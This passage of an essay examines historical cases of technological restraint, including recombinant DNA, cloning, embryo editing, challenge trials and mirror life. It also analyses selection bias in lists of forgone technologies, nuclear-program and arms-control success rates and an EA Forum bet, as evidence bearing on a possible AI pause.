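In the summer of 1973, after Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Paul Berg, whose group published a letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974. The group asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had assessed the risks. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second added DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all complied.

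About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The organizers kept the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. Most of the participants agreed to resume gene-splicing experiments under strict rules, after a halt of seven months.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in 1976. They set precautions for each type of experiment, ranging from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on the way out. Riskier experiments also required strains of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. Congress passed none of the proposed laws, according to the National Library of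 Medicine, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months and adopted its own ordinance in 1977.

Some scientists wanted a much longer ban. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that the results would be irreversible, and Liebe Cavalieri of Cornell suggested that the Nobel Committee promise never to reward such research, as Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) recounts. Berg won a Nobel Prize for his gene-splicing work in 1980. By then, experience had convinced most biologists that the dangers were small. NIH loosened its rules in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most routine experiments no longer needed its advance approval. Work with dangerous pathogens still requires a safety committee's consent.

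Companies moved into gene splicing before the rules were loosened. An early experiment, in which John Morrow and colleagues copied frog DNA inside bacteria, alarmed scientists but also encouraged entrepreneurs, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened a few months before the NIH rules came out, and human insulin from spliced bacteria was on sale by 1982.

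Scientists paused gene splicing briefly, then expanded it under regulation. The technique worked and many people wanted it, so safety is the only one of the four reasons that explains the halt. The pause is good evidence that scientists can stop valuable work until they have met a condition, but it doesn't show that a permanent ban would work, since those who stopped expected to start again soon. The pause was also easier because few scientists were involved and most depended on the same funders.

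Europe was much stricter about genetically modified crops, one product of gene splicing. The EU stopped approving new ones in 1998, soon after mad cow disease had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Approvals resumed in 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay had been illegal. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban the growing of approved crops, and more than half have done so. Farmers in the EU grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. The crops do well elsewhere, so technical difficulty can't explain why Europe grows so little. The EU's own scientific reviews gave little support to the safety fears. Shoppers saw no benefit and many disliked the idea, so supermarkets didn't want the products. But Europe still imports millions of tons of modified soy every year to feed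 its livestock. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited crops from the rules.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton quickly barred federal money for cloning people. Many technologists thought the funding ban was pointless. In old issues of the magazine *Wired*, the political scientist Dave Karpf found confident predictions that someone would clone a human anyway. The physicist Richard Seed wrote there in 1998 that cloning was inevitable and that "if I don't do it, someone else will". A cover story in February 2001 predicted a human clone within 12 months. Michael Bishop, the president of Infigen, a company with a claim to a patent on animal cloning, told the magazine that somebody had probably cloned a human already because it was "too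 bloody easy".

Infigen lost a patent dispute and closed in 2003. The Raelians, a UFO sect, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. The 2001 prediction was therefore wrong by its own deadline, which most claims of inevitability don't have.

Part of the reason was that cloning was very hard. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts. In 2003 American researchers who had failed with hundreds of monkey eggs reported a likely cause. To clone an animal, a scientist removes the nucleus of an egg and replaces it with one from another cell. In monkeys, removing the nucleus also removed proteins that the egg needs to sort its chromosomes when it divides. Scientists in Shanghai solved the problem well enough to announce two cloned macaques in 2018, but it took 79 embryos implanted in 21 surrogate mothers. Both monkeys came from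 fetal cells. When the team used adult cells, two babies were born, and both died soon afterward.

Technical difficulty could therefore explain most of the first twenty years. It is a weaker explanation now, because the cloned monkeys removed the strongest reason to think primate cloning was impossible. Researchers in Oregon had also made cloned human embryos in 2013 as a source of stem cells, without trying to start a pregnancy.

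Given those failure rates, a clinic that tried cloning would probably cause many miscarriages and the deaths of some babies before it produced a healthy child. Other objections would remain even if cloning were safe, for example that parents would expect the child to repeat someone else's life. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal ban, because Congress couldn't agree on whether to prohibit cloning embryos for research as well. Almost no government defended cloning babies, but the same dispute over research prevented a UN treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it because they wanted to allow the research.

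Karpf puts more weight on how laboratories work. In 1998 *Wired* ran a story, written as if it were true, about a university team that secretly clones a girl. Karpf points out that such a team would have to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reports, and that everyone on it would lose their job if caught. Basic research is also expensive. In Karpf's view, venture capitalists accept known risks but not the open-ended uncertainty of early science, so a government can stop a field without banning it by withholding public money.

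Demand for human cloning was small and came from grieving parents, some infertile couples and a few rich eccentrics. Fertility clinics could already help most couples have a child. Companies sell cloned cats and dogs for around $50,000 each, so the bans may well have prevented a small human market. Karpf assumes that nobody today regrets the lack of human clones. That is a fair point against *Wired*, but if he is right, cloning is weaker evidence that people can resist a technology of great economic value.

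### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable gene editing has better prospects as a business. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

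Restraint failed in this case, and the state punished the person who broke it. No one has publicly repeated the experiment. Every year for about a decade, the US Congress has attached a passage of about 100 words to its spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any study that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban would lapse if Congress left the passage out. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University told Undark (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026) that the measure has given people time to discuss whether the ban should be permanent.

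Several companies hope to use the technology if the rules change. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie became the first to announce such plans publicly, with a company then named Manhattan Project (NPR, 2025). That company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promised at its launch to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. By September it was testing its technology on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). A rival, Preventive, whose investors include the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

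Most scientific bodies oppose going ahead with heritable genome editing. In May 2025, three organizations that represent researchers and firms in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November, after news reports about the companies (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). They may be right, but their members sell or study treatments for people who are already alive, so they would lose little from a moratorium and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against gene therapy.

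The three organizations estimate that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a meeting in Berkeley that with enough money someone could probably do it abroad in 12 to 24 months. The estimates differ partly because Berry was estimating when someone could try it, while the organizations were estimating when doctors would understand the risks.

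Those risks arise because CRISPR, the tool He Jiankui used, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) reports that early human embryos repair such breaks much less reliably than damage to one strand. A newer method, base editing, changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used it on single-cell human embryos to edit genes that affect cholesterol and the fetal form of hemoglobin. A scientist who was not involved said "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

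Base editing may still change only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure about the rest before it starts a pregnancy.

The restraint applies only to pregnancies, and scientists still edit human embryos for research. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge (2026) announced that its researchers had edited human embryos to find out what one gene does in early development. Each such study also brings clinical use a little closer.

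Few couples have a medical need for embryo editing, because those who risk passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Perhaps 200 couples in India are certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa may be in the same position with sickle cell disease.

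At the Berkeley meeting, Berry said the real purpose was enhancement, such as smarter children. The market for that could be enormous if the technology worked, but intelligence depends on a very large number of genes, and experts doubt that editing could raise it much. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the meeting's organizers, thinks AI will probably destroy the world and hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing that. People who want restraint in one technology may therefore oppose it in another.

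The safety concern alone currently justifies waiting, and most of the scientific bodies rely on it. If better tools resolve that concern, the ban will depend on ethical objections to choosing the traits of future people. Nobody has yet tested those objections against a working product.

### Vaccine challenge trials

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it or a placebo to tens of thousands of people and waiting for some to fall ill. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people in its COVID-19 trial and counted 170 cases. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect every volunteer, so about a hundred people may be enough and results come within weeks.

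No one tested a COVID-19 vaccine by deliberately infecting people until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the normal route. AI Impacts estimates that this cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a later title for the Korzekwa essay that also discusses nuclear costs, such trials would have produced a vaccine "more than a month" earlier, which would have been worth billions or trillions of dollars. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that puts the gain at one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. The second range is the first multiplied by 720,000 years of life per month. If each person who died lost about ten years of life, a month's delay led to around 72,000 deaths.

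The low end of these ranges is easier to believe. Eight months before the first American authorization in December 2020, Moderna had given its vaccine to only a few dozen people. Researchers also need time to grow a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. The British program, the first in the world, infected its first volunteers in March 2021, when millions of people had already been vaccinated. Regulators would still have wanted a large trial to look for rare side effects, and factories couldn't make enough doses in the first months anyway. The upper estimate of $10 trillion is more than the world produced in an average month of 2020. A saving of about a month, worth perhaps $1 trillion, is plausible if governments had started preparing in January 2020.

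Challenge trials are also less of a taboo than AI Impacts suggests. Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, but an expert quoted by PharmaVoice says that about 30 begin every year, or 2 percent of all infectious disease trials. Doctors have infected volunteers with influenza, malaria and cholera, and the FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 based on a challenge trial. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) reviews the trials' successes and practical limits. Serious harm is rare. A review described in Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science* found that 0.2 percent of volunteers had a serious adverse event and none died. But ethics boards mostly approve trials of diseases that are mild or curable, and in 2020 COVID-19 had no reliable treatment.

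So review boards and regulators allowed some deliberate infection, but they wouldn't let researchers give healthy people a new and sometimes deadly disease. Tens of thousands of people had volunteered and were willing to take the risk. The safety concern was for these volunteers. The ethical objection was that they couldn't properly consent to a danger nobody understood yet, or that doctors shouldn't deliberately make anyone ill.

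AI Impacts has another explanation, which it calls "asymmetric justice". At American universities and hospitals, institutional review boards must approve research on people. Congress required these boards in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis for decades to study the disease. When a board approves a trial, people will blame it if a volunteer dies but give its members little credit if the trial goes well. If the board refuses a trial that would have made a vaccine available sooner, thousands of people may die, but no family can trace a death to that decision.

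COVID-19 killed roughly one in 10,000 infected people in their twenties, so a trial with 100 volunteers of that age would have had about a 1 percent chance of killing one of them. That risk is tiny compared with the 72,000 lives that each month gained would have saved, but a board responsible only for the volunteers has no reason to compare the two.

The fear of blame is reasonable. In 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and the government suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. No board has lost its authority for being too slow. Grace's list includes a similar case. After a few children in an early trial of a strep A vaccine developed rheumatic fever following their injections, the FDA barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Strep A bacteria kill about 500,000 people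 a year.

British reviewers approved a COVID-19 challenge study in February 2021. American institutions declined to approve one, according to Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* (2025). The British reviewers presumably feared one-sided blame too, so that fear can't fully explain the American refusals. The British government had asked for the study and was paying for it, which probably made approval safer for the reviewers.

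Korzekwa concludes from this that restraint lasts when the people who decide about safety don't share in the profits, and thinks similar boards for AI are worth considering. But challenge trials are a doubtful example of resisting temptation, because the boards had nothing to gain from an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa concedes that it isn't clear Pfizer or Moderna stood to gain anything either, since they could have sold their doses just as well a month or two later.

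### Mirror life

Mirror life doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth nearly always uses the same one. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. In principle, biologists could build a bacterium with these molecules reversed, and they may be able to do so in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organization RAND.

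In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, so it might starve, but the scientists thought it could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness.

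Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up. As with Berg in the 1970s, the warning came partly from people who could have done the work. John Glass, another synthetic biologist in the group, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect.

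Scientists have since discussed the threat of mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes an international community that has taken up the problem. Some are pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions on the research. Cara (2026) interviews people on the question in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* The RAND guide, published two years after the warning, was still meant to explain the basic facts to policymakers.

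The restraint on building mirror bacteria comes almost entirely from fears about safety, but it has been easy so far because nobody can build one and hardly anyone has a use for one. The commercial interest is in individual mirror molecules, which could make good drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

The harder decision is whether to ban mirror versions of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would let drug researchers make long mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also be one of the biggest steps toward a living mirror cell. In 2022 Ting Zhu's laboratory in China used a mirror enzyme to make the long RNA molecules that such a ribosome would need. A ban on mirror cells would have almost no effect on drug researchers, whereas a ban on mirror ribosomes would take away a tool that some of them are already trying to build. Scientists agree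 much less about banning mirror ribosomes.

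## Are the lists a biased sample of history?

Maas, Grace and the other compilers looked for technologies that people had turned down, and found many. None of them compiled a matching list of technologies that alarmed people but were built anyway, such as the hydrogen bomb or the armed drone. This selection bias weakens some uses of the lists more than others.

### Why a list of forgone technologies gives no rate

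The rate at which people hold back is F / (F + B), where F is the number of comparable technologies they gave up and B is the number they built. The lists supply only F, which isn't enough to calculate the rate.

Even a carefully compiled list of 30 solid cases can't show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the comparable technologies that people built. If they built 20 over the same period, they gave up 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, and restraint is the normal outcome. If they built 970, they gave up 30 out of 1,000, or 3 percent, and anyone proposing a pause is asking for something very unusual.

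Working harder on the list barely helps, as the same example shows:

| Forgone technologies | Rate if people built 20 others | Rate if people built 970 others |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as listed | 60% | 3% |
| 60, if the compiler missed half of them | 75% | 6% |
| 20, if ten of the cases were bogus | 50% | 2% |

Mistakes on the list change the answer somewhat, but not knowing B changes it by a factor of twenty or so.

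Deciding which technologies are comparable takes a lot of judgment. For the AI debate, a sensible set would contain technologies that somebody could build or nearly build, that promised the builder a large gain, and that a fair number of informed people thought dangerous. Nobody has drawn up that set, and anyone who tries will have to decide what counts as one technology. For example, biological weapons are a single entry on Grace's list, but the US Army alone had stockpiled seven different agents.

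Collecting only cases of restraint also makes it hard to learn what causes restraint. AI Impacts concluded from its three case studies that social attitudes strongly influence whether anyone pursues a technology. In all three, attitudes were hostile and the technology stalled, so the studies can't show how often hostile attitudes fail to stop a technology. To learn that, the researchers would need cases where restraint failed, such as the bombing of cities. Governments banned attacks on undefended cities in 1907, but air forces burned down dozens of cities in the Second World War.

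### Errors that make restraint look too common

Some entries describe technologies that would never have worked. For example, governments promised not to steer hurricanes at each other when they had no way to do so. People who compile these lists are prone to including such entries because much of the paperwork on an abandoned project was written by people seeking money for it, who naturally described it as promising.

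Compilers can also mistake a decision made for practical reasons for one made out of caution. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organizations drop AI systems or decide against building them. From about 160 academic papers, news stories and industry reports, they sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from users and other affected people, technical trouble during development, changes inside the organization, lack of resources, and the law. They then checked the groups against a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. The reasons often had nothing to do with ethics, such as a data set that was too small or a customer who didn't want the product. An outsider who knows only that a company dropped a risky system could easily overestimate how much ethical concerns influenced the decision.

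Secrecy can also lead a list to include technologies that were never given up. A list compiled in 1978 would probably have said that both superpowers had forgone biological weapons, although the Soviet program Biopreparat was already secretly developing them. AI Impacts notes that governments will do things in secret that others consider unethical, and cites this program as the best example it could think of. A list made today could contain a similar mistake, and it might take a defector to reveal it.

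### Maas's argument that restraint looks too rare

Maas thinks there are errors in the other direction too, and describes the survey in Verfassungsblog as possibly a low estimate. Maas argues that some abandoned projects left no public records, that others are so absent from modern life that historians wouldn't think anyone had considered them, and that people tend to dismiss the rest as never viable.

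Once a project ends, nobody funds the work that might have shown it was feasible, so the recorded doubts about it go unanswered. Fifty years later, a decision to stop that was partly about risk can look purely technical.

Researchers could roughly test the first two parts by looking at what emerges when archives open. The two radiological weapons programs that historians have added to Maas's three fit the argument. But newly available evidence also exposed Biopreparat, a case of building in secret. For a fair test, researchers would choose a batch of newly declassified files without regard to their contents, then count the previously unknown cases of forgone technologies and of secret building.

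Foreign spies were looking for nuclear weapons programs at the time, so there is some evidence about how many the lists could have missed. A scholar writing for Good Authority, a political science website, calculates that American and British estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons were right well over 90 percent of the time, though continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. If the best agencies were that accurate, there probably aren't many serious nuclear programs that nobody has heard of. A cabinet that discussed a bomb for a month and lost interest could still have escaped notice. The argument that the lists miss cases is probably stronger for research that needs only a laboratory and a few people.

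Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and later making a second catch. If the catches are independent, the population is roughly the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals in both. The same method could in principle estimate the number of forgone technologies, including those on neither list. Maas's sixteen published entries and Grace's ten have two in common, which gives 16 × 10 / 2 = 80. That is only half of the 160 candidates in Maas's own working table, so the estimate is clearly unreliable. The two compilers used different rules, and Grace had seen Maas's spreadsheet. The method would need two teams using the same rule and working independently.

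Chappidi and Singh point out that earlier research on abandoned AI systems mostly covered systems already in use, rather than those that organizations dropped before release or never started. Maas is therefore right that unbuilt technologies are easy to miss. But when Chappidi and Singh looked at these earlier stages, many of the reasons they found were mundane. If that is typical, better records would lengthen the list of unbuilt technologies more than the list of technologies that people gave up out of caution.

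The third part of Maas's argument is much harder to test, and it could become unfalsifiable in the same way as the inevitability claim. If a government said that a weapon was useless, a believer in restraint can always reply that the government made up this excuse later. We can partly check by looking at what other governments concluded at about the same time. The Soviet Union's continued work on germ weapons counts against the American judgment that they were of little use. Every government known to have looked into radiological weapons dropped them, so those probably were poor weapons.

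### What the nuclear programs show

Scholars have tried to list every nuclear weapons program, including the ones that produced a bomb, so their lists can be used to estimate what share of states stopped short of building one. About ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. If Maas is right that 31 to 38 undertook or considered a program, then 21 to 28 of them, or 68 to 74 percent, stopped short.

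That figure is sensitive to what counts as a program:

| What counts as a case | Cases | Stopped short | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs undertaken or considered, upper count in Verfassungsblog | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| Countries that at least explored a program, Bleek | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Separate programs, Monteiro and Debs | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Countries with a program, Monteiro and Debs | 27 | 17 | 63% |
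| Countries that launched a program, Bleek | 17 | 7 | 41% |

The share of countries that stopped short drops most when only those that launched a program are counted. Two thirds of the countries that stopped short in Bleek's count had only explored the possibility. If the right number of launched programs is 16, as another summary of the same paper reports, the share falls further, to 38 percent. A country that looked into a bomb and decided against it may have shown real restraint, or its defense ministry may only have commissioned a study that was ignored.

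The two counts of 31 match by coincidence. Monteiro and Debs count programs, and Australia, Iran, Taiwan and Yugoslavia each have two because they stopped and later started again. A country that restarts its program and stops again can therefore count as two cases of restraint. Iran's second program and Syria's had no end date when Monteiro and Debs coded them in 2014, so "stopped short" means only that the country hadn't built a bomb by then. They also include Argentina, though they doubt it ever wanted a bomb. They leave out Indonesia, which announced in the mid-1960s that it would get the bomb but apparently never considered investing in the technology.

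Specialists know about these problems. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that the start and end dates of nuclear programs are ambiguous and that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold up under other codings. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that adding or recoding a few cases can reverse a result, because so few states have built a bomb.

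Monteiro and Debs record 12 programs in countries formally allied with a nuclear power, and seven of those stopped short, including Italy's, West Germany's and South Korea's. If an ally's bomb counts as a substitute, these seven are not cases of restraint, which leaves 14 among the 31 programs, or 45 percent. Iraq, Syria and Iran are also doubtful cases, because other countries bombed their nuclear facilities. Without those three, the count falls to 11 of 31, or 35 percent.

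The same data don't support the conclusion that allied protection explains most of the restraint. Of the 13 programs for which Monteiro and Debs record no nuclear ally, 11 (85 percent) stopped short, compared with 58 percent of the programs with a formal ally. One likely reason is that isolated, weak countries were easier to threaten, sanction or bomb. Another is selection bias, because countries that felt safe enough under American protection never started a program and so don't appear in the table.

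Between about a third and three quarters of nuclear programs ended in restraint, depending on choices that reasonable people make differently. Even the lowest figure counts against the view that states always build a decisive weapon when they can. But these are decisions by individual states, most of them about whether to copy a weapon that others already had. If we count technologies instead, nuclear weapons are a single case, and they were built. Counting by state is closer to a pause by one country, while counting by technology is closer to a worldwide pause, which fails if anyone with the means goes ahead.

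### Arms control attempts, including the failures

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, provide the other useful set. Their table, which comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis, covers 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and gives a verdict on each. The verdicts add up as follows:

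| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful or generally successful | 25 | Blinding lasers; weapons of mass destruction in space; Tokugawa Japan's limits on firearms |
| Partly successful | 3 | Incendiary weapons; exports of missile technology |
| Worked during the Cold War or just after, then collapsed | 3 | Missile defenses; intermediate-range missiles; conventional forces in Europe |
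| Short-lived | 3 | Bombing from balloons; the size of navies |
| Overtaken by technology | 1 | Small explosive projectiles |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows; gas shells before the First World War; limits on submarine warfare |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned or barbed arrows |

Excluding the three unknowns, 25 of 41 attempts (61 percent) succeeded. Yet Scharre and Lamberth write that arms control is "the exception rather than the rule". The two statements are compatible because the table covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit. States have mostly bought tanks, machine guns and aircraft carriers without any agreement to hold back. Governments also tend to put effort into agreements they think have a chance. The 61 percent is therefore the success rate among fairly serious attempts, and the rate for weapons in general must be much lower. The table also omits some failed attempts, such as the proposed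 treaty on radiological weapons.

Some of the verdicts are generous. The table lists anti-satellite weapons as a case of successful tacit restraint by the two superpowers, although the Soviet Union had an interceptor in service by the late 1970s and the United States destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 1985. It lists neutron bombs the same way, although the United States built hundreds of the warheads in the 1980s and stored them on its own territory. It rates the ban on biological weapons as generally successful with some exceptions, although one exception was the largest germ weapons program in history. Moving these three out of the top row reduces the success rate to 22 out of 41, or 54 percent. Later events can also change a verdict. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty against land mines since Scharre and Lamberth rated it generally successful.

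Each row also has equal weight. Keeping weapons off the moon, where nobody had a use for them, counts as much as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries.

Including the failures reveals patterns that a list of successes would hide. Ten of the attempts with known outcomes aimed only to spare people unnecessary suffering, mostly by banning weapons with especially cruel effects on soldiers, and eight of them succeeded. Another eight aimed only to protect civilians, and only two of those succeeded, the bans on land mines and cluster munitions.

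Scharre and Lamberth suggest why. Agreements that ban a weapon outright have mostly held, while those that allow it against some targets and not others have tended to break down in wartime. For example, submarine crews were supposed to make sure a merchant ship's crew was safe before sinking the ship, but surfacing to do this made the submarine an easy target. Clear rules help, and so does needing only a few countries to agree. They think that whether states want a limit at all depends most on how useful the weapon is. Many of the successes they list involve weapons that weren't very effective.

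The contrast between outright bans and partial rules is probably the most useful part of the table for thinking about an AI pause, though it rests on few cases. It suggests that a rule against training systems above a certain size would be easier to keep than a rule that permits training only for good purposes.

### What selection bias leaves standing

Grace's existence proof still holds, since it needs only one sound case, however she found it. A smaller problem is that a search through many candidates can turn up false cases that look convincing. Suppose that none of the 160 candidates in Maas's working table were real cases of restraint, but that each had a 5 percent chance of looking like one because of a misleading memo or a flattering memoir. About eight would then look convincing, and a compiler would write about those eight. The best cases therefore need checking by historians who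 have no stake in the result. Such historians have studied the American germ weapons program and blinding lasers a good deal, but most of the other entries very little.

The base-rate argument is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's letter is right that society has paused other dangerous technologies, but that doesn't show whether such pauses are common. Nobody has a denominator for technology in general, so there is no respectable estimate of the rate. Rates are available only for narrower questions, such as what share of nuclear programs stopped short of building a weapon and what share of arms control attempts worked.

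### How to do it better

A better study would include every technology that people at the time expected to be feasible, valuable to its builder and dangerous, whatever happened to it afterward. Researchers would find these technologies in documents written before the outcome was known, such as military research plans and published forecasts. One ready-made source is the list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. It includes some control of the weather and nuclear explosives for mining, but also home computers.

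Something close to this already exists for nuclear weapons. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), the political scientist Nicholas Miller graded declassified American intelligence estimates from 1957 to 1966. The estimates recorded what analysts thought other countries wanted and would do, usually over the next ten years. Miller converted their words into probabilities, left out 54 judgments too vague to grade, and compared the remaining 199 with what happened. He counted a judgment as correct if the analysts had given better than even odds to what actually happened.

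Close to 80 percent of the judgments were correct, but the early ones were poor. In 1957 and 1958, only 44 percent of the predictions that a country would move toward nuclear weapons came true. From 1960 to 1966, 84 percent did. The improvement was even larger for events that the analysts treated as certain, of which 6 of 14 happened in the first period and 29 of 31 in the second.

Old expectations can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to measure restraint. A compiler relying on the estimates of 1957 and 1958 would have found a lot of restraint in countries such as Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands. Much of it would have been an artifact of bad forecasts, since the analysts had credited these countries with intentions they didn't have. Maas's observation that restraint was more common than people at the time expected may partly reflect the same error. A study would need separate evidence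 that somebody considered the technology and decided against it.

At least two people should classify each case independently, judging the technology's prospects only from documents written at the time. They should record what happened separately from why, because the motive is a matter of interpretation. Chappidi and Singh's six groups of reasons would be a reasonable starting point for classifying motives. The researchers should also publish their disagreements and rerun the results under other people's classifications. Miller did this with Bleek's dates and found that 75 percent of the judgments were correct. Technologies that somebody may still build need their own category.

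A hundred or so cases would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about ten percentage points. More would be better, because the rate that matters for AI is the rate among technologies with very large expected gains, and few of the hundred would be in that group.

Hindsight would be the hardest problem, because everyone involved would know how the twentieth century turned out. A historian reading a 1965 plan to dig a canal with nuclear explosives knows that nobody dug it, and so will tend to notice the difficulties. The only complete solution is to start now with technologies whose outcomes are still unknown, such as mirror bacteria, edited embryos and aerosols in the stratosphere. Researchers would write down who could build each one, what the builder would gain and what people fear, then check what had happened after ten and twenty years. That would be too slow to settle the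 present argument about AI, so the historical version should come first.

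## Were the forgone technologies worth much to those who gave them up?

Even a fair sample of forgone technologies could mislead if most of them were worth little to the people who gave them up. Turning down a gigaton bomb that no general has a use for is easy, and it is little evidence about whether a company would turn down a product that could earn it hundreds of billions of dollars. Critics of an AI pause suspect that most of the listed technologies were similarly easy to give up, and that people hold back only when they lose almost nothing by doing so.

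### A bet about the last 150 years

A blunt version of this objection comes from the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which held a debate in September 2023 on whether to push for an AI pause. Ben West's *Debate series* (2023) lists the invited participants, who included Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, and David Manheim of ALTER, a nonprofit that works on long-term risks. Belrose's essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), argued among other things that too few countries would ever join a pause. Manheim disputed this in the comments, and Gerald Monroe, a forum user who was not an invited debater, argued against Manheim. Elsewhere on the forum, Monroe proposes building powerful AI "as fast as feasible".

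Manheim first cited nuclear arms treaties and OPEC, the oil cartel, whose members limit their output although each could earn more by cheating. Monroe replied that the great powers signed those treaties only after building enormous arsenals, and that OPEC limits output to raise profits. A promise to stop pumping oil altogether would be different. These are fair answers, though OPEC shows that holding back is sometimes the profitable choice.

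On September 20 Monroe went further, writing that nobody had effectively banned any "very powerful, short term useful, profitable or military technologies" in the last 150 years. He said one would have to go back to the 1240s to find a case, but didn't name it. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim couldn't find a counterexample. Manheim named CFCs and human cloning, but granted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind and added that the bet was worded too loosely for anyone to settle. In his next reply, Monroe discussed how engineers make AI systems reliable and didn't address either example.

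Manheim was right about the wording. Without "very powerful", the claim is plainly false, since leaded petrol was useful and profitable and blinding lasers were close to going on sale. A strict reading of "very powerful" covers hardly anything except nuclear weapons, and the lack of bans in so small a class proves very little. A more useful question is how much anyone lost by giving up CFCs or cloning.

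### What DuPont lost by giving up CFCs

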